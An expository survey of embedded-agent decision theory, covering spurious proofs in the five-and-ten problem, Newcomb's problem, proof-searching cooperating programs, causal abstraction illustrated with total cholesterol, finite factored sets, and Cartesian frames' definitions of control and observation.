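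Checking for proofs of every length requires an *oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists, because no ordinary program can always do this. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives a version that needs no oracle. Suppose we know that the honest proofs in Newcomb's problem have at most 1,000 characters. If a spurious proof were also that short, the agent could combine it with an honest one to prove, in slightly more than 2,000 characters, that it won't take some action. So the agent only needs to apply the rule to proofs up to that length. It then finds no spurious proof of up to 1,000 characters, and can safely choose once it has found the honest ones.

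This requires knowing the length of the honest proofs in advance. A commenter noticed that the length might depend on how far the agent applies the rule, because that number is part of the agent's code. Nesov agreed that this can happen, though it doesn't in his example.

The rule may also fail if the agent draws only some of the conclusions it could draw. In a comment under the online essay *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that proves "I take the five, and 1 + 1 = 2" but never separately proves "I take the five". The rule would not apply, but the agent could still use what it had proved to complete the argument for taking the five.

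Having the agent ignore proofs about its own action doesn't work either. Garrabrant imagines that you and a twin with the same source code each choose a bill, and you both get nothing if your choices differ. If you can prove by Löb's theorem that your twin takes the five, you will conclude that taking the ten pays nothing. You would still use this proof if you ignored proofs about yourself, because it is about your twin.

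A predictor that is much less powerful than the agent causes a different problem. If the agent can simulate the predictor to learn its prediction, it will treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000, less than it would have got if it couldn't simulate the predictor.

Nesov suggests extending the diagonal rule to the predictor. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent first searches briefly for a proof that the predictor has put the million in the box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. Taking both would make the predictor wrong, so if both reason correctly, the agent finds no such proof. Nesov hopes that the agent will then find a proof that the predictor expects one box *if* the agent takes one,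 and decide before fully simulating the predictor. He lists proving that this works as an open problem.

Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov replied that he wasn't proposing a complete procedure, but suggested a general definition of control. An agent gains control over an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given each decision it might make. This definition applies equally to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the bill in the agent's hand, and facts we don't usually think of as having a location.

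### Preference as a definition

In a follow-up essay, Nesov removes the need for a world program. The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers). We add two names to this theory, A for the agent's actual action and O for the actual outcome, and we add axioms that define them. These axioms could describe an agent program and a world program, but O could also be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure.

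The agent now looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A = X, then O = Y". X must come from a list of actions that the agent knows how to perform. The name A isn't on the list, because the agent can't follow the instruction "do whatever you will actually do". It can easily prove "if A = A, then O = O", but this doesn't help it choose.

Nesov uses *possible worlds* to mean the outcomes that appear in the statements the agent proves. In Newcomb's problem, the $1,000 outcome is a possible world only because the agent has proved a statement that mentions it. Savage starts with a set of states and defines acts as functions on them, whereas this agent starts with definitions of its action and the outcome and derives the possible worlds. The possible worlds may be a small and oddly structured subset of the outcomes the theory can describe. For example, outcomes in general might be whole numbers,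 while the possible worlds are all prime.

Because the agent uses outcomes only to rank its actions, Nesov replaces O with U, the actual utility. He calls the axioms that define U the agent's *preference*. This preference defines one number instead of a list of numbers for different worlds. The agent then has to find a utility function *F* that meets two conditions.

- The agent can prove that *F*(A) = U.
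- For each action X on its list, the agent can prove what number *F*(X) is.

In Newcomb's problem, *F*(1) = 1,000,000 and *F*(2) = 1,000. Without the second condition, *F* could assign U to every action. This would satisfy the first condition, but the agent couldn't use *F* to choose an action because it doesn't know the value of U.

Only one such function can exist on the listed actions. If *F* and *G* gave different values to taking both boxes, the agent could prove that taking both leads to a contradiction, which would cause the usual problem. Once the agent has found *F*, it can discard the original definition of U, because *F* and the definition of A together determine the same number.

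The definition of U matters as well as its value. If the agent takes one box, U equals 1,000,000. "The number of grams in a tonne" also defines 1,000,000, but no decision affects which number that phrase defines. The agent's decision determines which number the definition of U refers to, without changing any number. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes the theory similarly. It presents the theory as a variant of updateless decision theory that uses first-order logic in place of Dai's unspecified module and emphasises control over which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

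Nesov's agent therefore assigns value to the actual world only. It doesn't need separate values for worlds that never come about, because these appear as a by-product of its proofs. This avoids the question of how an embedded agent could list all the states, but it makes the agent's choices depend on how its preference is written. One of Slepnev's readers pointed out that two programs can always return the same result yet differ in what someone with limited time can prove about them. An agent might therefore act differently given two equivalent definitions of U.

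### The parity of your open eyes

If control requires only that a fact depend on your decision in a way you can work out, you can control abstract features. A participant in a discussion of Nesov's ideas offered an apparent counterexample. Whether the number of eyes you have open is odd or even (its *parity*) depends on you, but the participant wouldn't say that you control it, because it is abstract. If a lamp came on whenever the number was odd, they would say that you control the lamp.

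Another participant replied that whether an eye is open is also abstract. This seems right, since a huge number of arrangements of molecules count as an open eye. If we couldn't control things that are abstract in this sense, we probably couldn't control a lamp either.

Nesov's own answer is that decision theory uses the concept of control to present the consequences of possible decisions, so that the agent can evaluate them by its preferences. If an agent can value abstract things, a theory of control has to include them.

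Suppose both your eyes are open. If you close exactly one, the number of open eyes is odd, and if you leave both open or close both, it is even. You can work this out before you decide, so by Nesov's definition you control the parity, whether or not there is a lamp. You don't control whether 7 is a prime number, because it is prime whatever you do with your eyes.

Closing the left eye and closing the right eye have the same effect on parity, so "make the number odd" doesn't specify an action. This isn't a problem here because Nesov's agent chooses from a list of specific actions and then works out what follows for the parity. It never has to consider what would happen if the number became odd.

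The participant who raised the example also observed that infinitely many abstract facts depend on an agent. This makes control in Nesov's sense very common, and in his theory the agent's preferences determine which of these facts matter. Another worry in the same discussion was that preferences about abstractions, especially infinite ones, would add the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov called this scary. He had hoped to avoid it by limiting preferences to programs, as Dai did, but found he couldn't justify the limit.

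### When the agent has no proof

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, state the method as a definition of the best action. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks, one action at a time, whether Peano arithmetic proves that the action leads to that outcome. It returns the first action with such a proof, or the first action on a fixed list if there is none.

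For example, suppose you and an identical agent each choose whether to cooperate. You each get 2 if you both cooperate and 1 if you both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets nothing. The procedure finds no proof that either action gives you 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating gives you 2, so it returns "cooperate". It doesn't need to be given the other agent's location or the connection between the two agents, because the proof includes that information.

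Soares and Fallenstein accept that the procedure needs an oracle, since they want a definition rather than a practical program. They are more concerned that it works only if there is a proof of what an action leads to. There may be no such proof if chance affects the outcome, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will recommend.

The procedure can also go wrong when it evaluates a different agent. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which action would be best for a program that always chooses Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't choose Medium, so it also proves "if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure considers Medium before High, it will recommend Medium.

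The procedure doesn't make this mistake about an agent that runs it. If arithmetic proved that such an agent doesn't choose Medium, it would also prove that choosing Medium leads to the best payoff. The agent would then choose either Medium, which would contradict the proof, or another action that actually leads to the best payoff. So the agent gets the best outcome it can prove is attainable. But this means the recommendation can depend on whose decision we are evaluating, even when the actions and payoffs are the same.

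One of Slepnev's readers raised a related concern, that Slepnev's values for what "would happen" seem to depend on what a particular agent can prove. By contrast, if you are looking for the shortest route through several cities, each route has a length whatever program you use to search, so you can measure how close a quick method comes to the best answer. Slepnev replied that most of the proofs don't involve how the agent works, only where the world program runs it. The reader then asked what the proofs add, since we could put each possible answer in those places and compare the results. "Admittedly, not much", Slepnev answered, except that his agent would also notice a program like `agent2`. Nesov uses that case to justify the method, so the proofs seem most valuable when the agent's influence is hard to locate.

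Replacing proofs with probabilities would help with chance, but it wouldn't remove the spurious statements. Another reader of Slepnev's essay considers a world that returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that returning 1 pays 1, and 99% confident that returning 2 pays 5. It returns 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are then true in the logical sense, so we couldn't detect the problem by checking how often the agent's beliefs are true. Slepnev concluded that the difference between true and provable statements is central to decision theory.

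*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in agents that use logical induction. Their counterpart of the chicken rule is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each action to get some evidence of what it leads to. An agent that sometimes took the ten would learn what ten dollars is worth.

But Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Suppose you are applying to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. A theft you commit at random might do you no harm, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as an isolated fault. If you concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and planned to do it, the interviewer would see the plan in your code and not hire you. The random theft and the planned one are the same physical act, but they have different consequences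 because other people respond to the reasoning behind the act.

### Programs that read one another

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) made bounded proof search more precise in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They study programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One program, DupocBot, searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

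Andrew Critch and others showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each copy seems to need a proof about the other first. If there is a short proof that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length turns this conditional into a proof that they do cooperate. This is the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that makes Demski and Garrabrant's agent take the five, but here it leads to the better result.

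Duclaux and colleagues specify the proof system and check their results with Lean, a computer program that verifies mathematical proofs. When a result depends on an unsolved question about the length of a proof, they prove the result assuming a particular answer. This addresses a weakness of the earlier essays, which often use "search for long enough" in place of a calculation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats cooperation between proof-searching programs as a proof of concept, showing that programs that can read one another can cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection.

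However, DupocBot doesn't have to solve the five-and-ten problem, because it looks for a proof of what its opponent does and then follows a fixed rule. Its designers, who are outside the program, have already compared what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it defected. DupocBot never makes that comparison itself, so it doesn't need an account of actions that its own code rules out.

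## Total cholesterol, and whether setting an abstract quantity has a definite result

Nesov's agent can control whether it has an odd or even number of eyes open, or which number a definition refers to, because it always chooses from a list of specific actions. People often choose less specifically. A doctor tells a patient to lower their cholesterol, or someone sets a room to 20 degrees, without deciding where each molecule goes. It isn't obvious that "What would happen if I did that?" has an answer in such cases.

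Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe a case where setting an abstract quantity, total cholesterol, has no definite result. Researchers find that high cholesterol seems to cause heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments on these diets give very different results.

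Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has 60 units of HDL and 160 of LDL, and that the patient's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is 10 + (LDL − HDL)/10.

| | HDL | LDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 160 | 220 | 20% |
| Diet A | 60 | 140 | 200 | 18% |
| Diet B | 30 | 170 | 200 | 24% |

Both diets set total cholesterol to 200, but one lowers the risk and the other raises it. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* if the value you give a variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

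In their own example, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium if exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 0.1 if the high one is HDL and 0.8 if it is LDL. If asked what setting the total to medium would do, we could give both figures, average them using our beliefs about how the change will come about, or answer "can't tell". A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single figure, which would be misleading because nothing in the trial would show that another drug with the same effect on the total might have the opposite effect on risk. According to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), real studies of total cholesterol often have conflicting results.

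### When the result is definite

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease at a medium total is 0.3, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in their example, because that disease has a probability of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if HDL is low.

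So an abstract feature is a well-defined target if every detailed way of giving it the same value has the same effect on what matters. If T is the coarse quantity and *x* and *x*′ are detailed settings, the condition is

if T(*x*) = T(*x*′), then P(outcome if we set *x*) = P(outcome if we set *x*′)

The parity of the number of your open eyes meets this condition if all that matters is whether a lamp comes on, and the lamp comes on when the number is odd. It no longer meets the condition if you also have grit in your left eye, because then it matters which eye is open.

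Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, express a similar idea as a relation between two causal models. A causal model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of other variables, and to *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a value of your choice. A function τ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. It also determines which coarse intervention ω(*i*), if any, corresponds to each detailed intervention *i*. The central requirement for the coarse model to be an *abstraction* of the detailed one is that

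τ(M_L(*u*, *i*)) = M_H(τ_U(*u*), ω(*i*))

for all background conditions *u* and all allowed interventions *i*. Here M_L and M_H give the states that the detailed and coarse models end up in, and τ_U translates the background conditions. On the left, we intervene in detail and then describe the result coarsely. On the right, we describe the intervention coarsely and let the coarse model work out the result. Diets A and B both translate to "total = 200", so the right side gives one risk for both, but the left side gives 18% for one and 24% for the other. No coarse model with only the total and the risk can match both.

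The equation has to hold only for *allowed* interventions. If diet A is the only one available, it can hold, and lowering the total to 200 has a definite result. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. A model with only each group's total works if people can change only the advertisements, but "make voter 3 vote yes" has no clear counterpart in it. Whether a feature is a well-defined target therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on how the world works.

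Some coarse quantities can't change independently. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. You can set both counts together, but if you set the upper count to 5,000, the left count can't stay at zero.

### When the result is only roughly definite

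Few quantities in science pass this test exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure the largest gap between the two sides of the equation, and accept a coarse model if that gap is small enough for the purpose. If A and B are the only diets, a model that predicts a risk of 21% for a total of 200 is wrong by 3 percentage points for both diets.

The worst case can be too strict a standard. When you set a room to 70°F, you don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest, although this could give the right average. If the heater has a fan, the heat will probably spread fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore average the gap over an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If nine in ten patients who reach 200 do so with diet A, a model that predicts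 18% is wrong by 6 points at worst but by 0.6 on average.

This distribution is more useful to an observer than to the person choosing the diet. An observer can find out how patients usually lower their cholesterol. An agent that hasn't yet chosen would need a probability for its own choice, which Spohn and Levi say it can't have while deciding. If it knows about both diets, it should choose A. The distribution helps an agent mainly when something else, such as the fan, settles the details after the agent acts.

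Xia and Bareinboim (2025) also use a distribution over the details in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Under their *abstract invariance condition*, two detailed values can share a coarse value only if they have the same later effects. They point out that researchers can rarely check this condition. In their example, two insurance plans are cheap and one is expensive. A claim has a 0.9 chance of approval under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other, so "choose a cheap plan" has no definite result.

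Xia and Bareinboim treat a coarse setting as a random choice among the detailed settings it covers. Suppose the probabilities in that choice are the proportions in which a company offers these plans. One company offers the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and another does the reverse. A cheap plan from the first company has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 chance of leading to approval, but one from the second has only a 0.26 chance. The coarse choice therefore has a definite probability of success only once we know which company offers the plan.

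*Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) defines the result of setting an abstract quantity by using the mix of details that occurs naturally. In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, about 73% of people with a medium total have high LDL, so setting the total to medium would give a risk of about 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.61. But a drug that brought people's total to medium might produce a different mix.

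*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that setting the total could also mean either cutting HDL and LDL off from their usual causes, such as genes, or only forcing them to add up to the right figure while genes still affect the mix. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining an intervention on a group of variables as setting every variable in it, but then no intervention sets only the total. To test coarse models, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) samples a detailed intervention that fits each coarse one. These proposals give "set the total to medium" different precise meanings, and the phrase alone is not enough to choose between them.

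### A quantity and its coarse version in one model

An agent that sometimes thinks in coarse terms and sometimes in detail needs a model that can include both descriptions. The usual tool is Judea Pearl's causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Statistics about which variables are independent often show which way the arrows point. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, notes that this method assumes someone has already divided the world into suitable variables. If we include every variable we could define, many will be functions of one another, and he says the early form of Pearl's theory gives no way to infer their order from observations.

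HDL and LDL together determine total cholesterol, so once we know both, the total adds no information about heart disease, whichever way the causal arrows point. If the disease depends only on the total, then HDL and LDL also add no information once we know the total, so we can't tell from the statistics whether the disease responds to the total or to its components. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says that if two variables are copies of each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable is "looking at".

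The usual methods also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph requires it and never because some numbers happen to match. But in Spirtes and Scheines's second example, the total has a definite effect on heart disease because both ways of reaching a medium total happen to carry the same risk, 0.3. They had to modify the assumption to allow this.

Garrabrant replaces the graph with a finite set S of possibilities. A variable is a *partition* of S, which divides S into non-overlapping parts, one for each value of the variable. A *factorisation* of S is a set of partitions, each with more than one part, such that if we choose one part from each partition, the chosen parts always have exactly one element in common. The partitions in a factorisation are its *factors*, and they work like coordinates on a map.

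For two bits, S = {00, 01, 10, 11}, and we can define three variables.

| Variable | Parts |
|---|---|
| X, the first bit | {00, 01} and {10, 11} |
| Y, the second bit | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |
| Z, the exclusive-or (whether the bits differ) | {00, 11} and {01, 10} |

X and Y form a factorisation, because choosing a first bit and a second bit gives exactly one element. So do X and Z, and Y and Z. For example, if the first bit is 0 and the bits differ, the element must be 01. All three variables together don't form a factorisation, because the bits can't both be 0 and also differ. The only other factorisation of S has a single factor that puts each element in its own part.

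If we choose X and Y as the factors, the model still includes Z as a variable built from them. The coarse version of any variable is another partition, with fewer and larger parts, so the model can include both versions without an arrow between them. Garrabrant also defines an order in time using a variable's *history*, the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. In this model, X has the history {X} and Z has {X, Y}, so X comes before Z.

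Data can favour one factorisation over another, because factors have to be independent. Suppose someone sends a bit X, which is 0 in 70% of cases, and noise flips it in 10% of cases regardless of its value. Y is the bit received, and Z is whether the noise flipped it. X and Z are independent, but the other two pairs aren't, so the factors must be X and Z. The history of Y is then {X, Z}, and Y comes after X. We can therefore infer the order of X and Y from statistics about the two bits. In Pearl's framework, an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X would fit these statistics equally well.

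The choice of factors also affects what it means to change an abstract feature. Garrabrant defines a function that combines the values of some factors in one possibility with the values of the remaining factors in another. Suppose we start from 00 and want the bits to differ. If the factors are X and Y, we could change either bit and get 01 or 10. If the factors are X and Z, we can change Z alone, which gives 01.

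Finite factored sets don't help with total cholesterol. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL have four combinations, and the total has three values. The number of elements in a finite factored set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors. Since 4 isn't divisible by 3, the total can't be a factor of the set of combinations. A finite factored set can include the total as a variable, but it doesn't determine which way of reaching "medium" to consider.

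### Forecasts as coarse versions of the future

Garrabrant developed this theory partly to model agents. An agent uses a model of the future to choose an action, and its choice then affects the future. He suggests treating the agent's model as an abstract version of the actual future. For example, a chess player who expects a move to win a pawn has a very coarse description of the rest of the game.

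In the interview, Daniel Filan objects that this seems to create a loop. If the forecast is a function of what happens, there should be arrows from the future to the forecast, from the forecast to the move, and from the move to the future. Garrabrant replies that such loops come from confusing a variable with its coarse version. In his theory, the coarse version never comes later than the detailed one, since any factors that determine the detailed version also determine the coarse one.

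However, "no later" includes "at the same time". Z is coarser than the full pair of bits, but when X and Y are the factors, Z and the pair both have the history {X, Y}, so they come at the same time. Who wins a chess game may likewise depend on every factor that affects the moves. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecast comes before the choice it guides.

Filan also points out that forecasts can be wrong, in which case they aren't functions of the actual future. Garrabrant accepts this, but says that exact relations can still hold within a high-level model. For example, two calculators aren't perfectly reliable copies of each other, but for most purposes we can treat them as if they were. This reply is reasonable for a predictor that runs the agent's own program, but less convincing for a chess player, whose forecasts often fail for reasons that a useful model of the game would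 have to include.

Garrabrant doesn't think Newcomb's problem needs different levels of detail if the predictor is perfect and you can't see its prediction. A single variable, what you do, can then affect both the contents of the box and your choice. He thinks the levels are needed if you can partly simulate the predictor, because you would then be examining a prediction of your own computation while it runs. The prediction has to leave out some steps, since the whole computation can't fit inside itself.

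### Counterfactuals on a map

Wentworth's essay *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* describes an embedded agent's model as a map smaller than the territory it represents. He proposes that the agent change its action on the map to work out what would happen if it acted differently. In his example, an agent asks, "What would happen if I dropped this apple on that table?", when it can see from its own program that it won't drop the apple.

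A map that includes the agent's action but leaves out the code that produces it could help with the choice between five and ten dollars, because "I take the five" doesn't contradict anything on that map. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, by contrast, finds its spurious proof by reasoning about its own full code.

For plans to work, though, Wentworth requires counterfactuals on the map to correspond to counterfactuals on the territory. He also requires both to be causal models, and the agent must be able to recognise which parts of the map its own computations control. The first requirement is close to Beckers and Halpern's equation, and a map that showed only total cholesterol would fail it. It also means that there must be a fact about what would happen in the territory if a deterministic agent did something its code rules out. Treating the territory as a causal model assumes that such a fact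 exists. The agent may not need to know this fact when it chooses, but we would need to know it to judge whether the agent's map is good.

*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* suggests how to choose what to put on a map. A short summary of the electrical properties of each component in a circuit lets us answer a whole class of questions about voltages and currents. No such summary answers a mixed set of questions about a voltage, the masses of some components and the number of protons in a wire modulo 3, because each question needs different information. The number of protons modulo 3 is a definite feature of the wire, but an agent would rarely have a reason to include it in its map.

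Wentworth leaves open how an agent should treat copies of itself, which he considers a question for decision theory later, so his proposal doesn't settle whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. He also leaves open how to make a map that affects the territory it describes. For example, if a traffic map recommends the quietest road to everyone, that road will fill up. He suggests recommending several routes at random, and expects a theory of maps without such effects to lead naturally to rules for maps that have them.

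Demski replied that this might work, but that self-reference could change what kind of thing a belief is. Being unsure which road is quiet might differ fundamentally from having to treat the answer as random because it depends on the map's prediction.

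## Asking for chocolate, and how control depends on the level of description

Wentworth's proposal requires an agent to recognise which parts of its map it controls. Cartesian frames define control at any level of detail, so we can check whether an agent that controls something in a coarse description also controls it in a detailed one. Scott Garrabrant introduced them in a series of essays in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers.

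A *Cartesian frame* is a table. Each row is an act the agent can choose, each column is a way its environment could be, and each cell contains the world that results. If A is the set of acts, E the set of environments and W a set of possible worlds, the frame is a function that assigns a world *a* · *e* in W to each pair of *a* in A and *e* in E. These worlds can be as coarse as "you get an orange" and needn't be complete histories.

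This is much like Savage's table without the probabilities and utilities, except that we can draw many tables over the same worlds, each with its own boundary between agent and environment. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a sports team. If the team is the agent, its environment is the field and the other team. If one player is the agent, the environment also includes that player's teammates. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats such a boundary as a way of dividing up the world, not a basic feature of it.

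In the 2021 paper's main example, an agent can ask for chocolate or not, in four environments that differ in which snacks are available.

| | Oranges only | Apples only | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

In a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) defines three relations between an agent and a set S of worlds.

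- The agent can *ensure* S if at least one row contains only worlds in S.
- It can *prevent* S if at least one row contains no world in S.
- It *controls* S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

Let S contain only the world "chocolate". The agent can prevent S by not asking. It can't ensure S, because asking still leads to fruit if there is no chocolate. So it doesn't control whether it gets chocolate.

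Now assume that some chocolate is available, so we can delete the first two columns. Asking then always leads to chocolate and not asking never does, so the agent controls whether it gets chocolate. It still doesn't control whether it gets an orange. It can avoid an orange by asking for chocolate, but it can't guarantee one, because not asking leads to an apple in one of the remaining columns.

If two rows have no world in common, the agent controls the set of worlds in the first row. If every two rows share a world, the agent controls nothing, because for any set S it controlled, some shared world would have to be both inside and outside S. In the full snack table, both rows contain "orange" and "apple", so the agent controls nothing.

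### A meteor and a shared button

Garrabrant uses a similar table for an agent that sees the weather and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Its rows are policies.

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
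| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

In the last column, a meteor strikes the Earth before the agent is born. Without that column, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It also controls whether it has one exactly when it rains, although it doesn't control the rain. With that column included, every row contains the world "meteor", so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor, it has an umbrella.

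We would ordinarily say that you control whether you carry an umbrella, even though a meteor could have killed your ancestors. Garrabrant accepts that the result is counterintuitive. He mentions that we could instead describe an agent by what it can ensure and prevent, or say that, assuming there is no meteor, it has control. The second suggestion seems natural, but it makes control depend on which possibilities we leave out of the table. The definition also treats an extremely unlikely meteor the same way as a shop that is usually out of chocolate.

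How much detail the worlds include affects which assumptions we can state. One definition of assuming in *cartesian frames definitions* keeps only the columns whose worlds all belong to a chosen set. This works for "there is no meteor" but not for "chocolate is available", because the world "orange" occurs both with and without chocolate in stock. We can still delete the columns directly, as we did above, or use worlds that record what was available.

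Control also depends on the boundary around the agent. In an example from the Newsletter, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only two worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team, they control the button. Alice alone can ensure that someone presses it but can't prevent it, because Bob is now part of her environment.

An agent can even gain control by choosing between two situations in which it has none. Garrabrant claimed otherwise in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), but withdrew the claim when a reader, Ramana Kumar, sent a counterexample. The button can illustrate the counterexample. Suppose that under one rule the button works if either person presses it, and under another it works only if both do. Alice does not control whether the button works under either rule alone. But if she can choose the rule, she can ensure that it works by choosing the first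 and pressing, or prevent it from working by choosing the second and not pressing.

### Control in coarse and detailed tables

We make a table coarser by choosing a function *p* that assigns each world in W to a world in a smaller set V, then replacing every world *w* in the table with *p*(*w*). Garrabrant and colleagues let V contain the numbers 2 and 3, which represent how much the agent enjoys its snack. Both fruits become 2 and chocolate becomes 3. This makes the first two columns of the snack table identical, as well as the last two, so we can merge each pair.

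| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant proves that merging identical rows or columns never changes what an agent can control. For rows, this is Savage's rule that two acts are the same if they have the same outcome in every state.

The coarse table loses nothing that matters here, because the agent cares only about its enjoyment. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help with the general problem of when the best act in one of Savage's small worlds is also best in a larger one, but they don't give a test for this. Joyce approached the same problem by refining the small world.

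For control, however, Garrabrant's essay *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives an exact answer. Let T be a set of coarse worlds, and let S be the set of detailed worlds that *p* maps into T.

1. A cell of the detailed table is in S exactly when the same cell of the coarse table is in T.
2. So a row is entirely inside or outside S exactly when it is entirely inside or outside T, and the agent controls S exactly when it controls T.

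The proof requires S to include *every* detailed world that corresponds to T. The agent can ensure an enjoyment of 2 by not asking for chocolate, but it can't ensure that it gets an orange, even though "orange" is one of the worlds that correspond to 2.

A coarse description therefore can't create or destroy control over a feature that both descriptions can express, but it may be unable to express some of what the agent controls. In the Newsletter's deliberately unnatural example, the agent is the atmosphere, which can "choose" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't.

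| | Ice melts | Ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Don't trap it | neutral | cool |

Both rows contain "neutral", so the atmosphere controls nothing. If the description of each world also included what happened to the sunlight and the ice, the atmosphere would control whether sunlight was trapped. No set of the three temperatures corresponds to sunlight being trapped, because a neutral climate can occur with or without trapped sunlight.

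An agent can also control a feature that has no definite effect, such as total cholesterol. A patient may be able to lower the total from 220 to 200 with either of two diets, or keep it at 220 by changing nothing. This patient controls whether the total is 200 in both the coarse and detailed descriptions, even if the diets carry different risks. Control requires only one way to ensure the feature and one way to prevent it. The ways of ensuring it can have different effects, because choosing a row includes choosing between the diets.

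### A fact that becomes observable when we ignore heat

Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent can *observe* S if, for any two rows *a* and *b*, it has a row that gives the same world as *a* whenever the resulting world is in S and the same world as *b* whenever it isn't. This means the agent can make any of its choices depend on whether S is true.

In the umbrella table, the agent can observe whether it is raining. For example, the table has a row for "carry it only in rain", which combines "always carry it" when it rains with "never carry it" when it doesn't. If the agent had only the "always carry it" and "never carry it" rows, it couldn't observe the rain.

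No agent can both observe and control the same set, as long as the table has at least one column. Suppose that in some column *a* leads to a world in S and *b* leads to one outside it. If the agent could observe S, it would have a policy of doing *b* if S is true and *a* if it isn't. In this column, that policy would lead to a world outside S if S is true and to a world in S if it isn't, which is impossible.

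- If the result is in S, it must match the result of *b*, which is outside S.
- If the result is outside S, it must match the result of *a*, which is in S.

Both are impossible, so no such policy can exist. The same kind of contradiction arises when a predictor shows its prediction to an agent that always does the opposite. An observable fact must depend only on the column.

Under this definition, an agent with only one option can observe everything, because it has no choices to make. If an agent can bring about any world it likes, it can't observe anything that is in doubt. The agent with the umbrella can even observe the meteor that prevents its birth. The definition therefore seems a poor account of what people usually mean by observing. Garrabrant replies that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is what the agent's choices can depend on.

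*Functors and Coarse Worlds* shows that observation, unlike control, can change with the level of description. An AI receives a number and must say whether it is prime. Thinking makes the AI hot, but it can also get hot by wasting energy without thinking. Each world specifies whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right, and whether the AI is hot. The columns of this table show whether the number is prime, so the cells show only whether the answer is right and whether the AI is hot.

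| | Number is prime | Number isn't prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute, then answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

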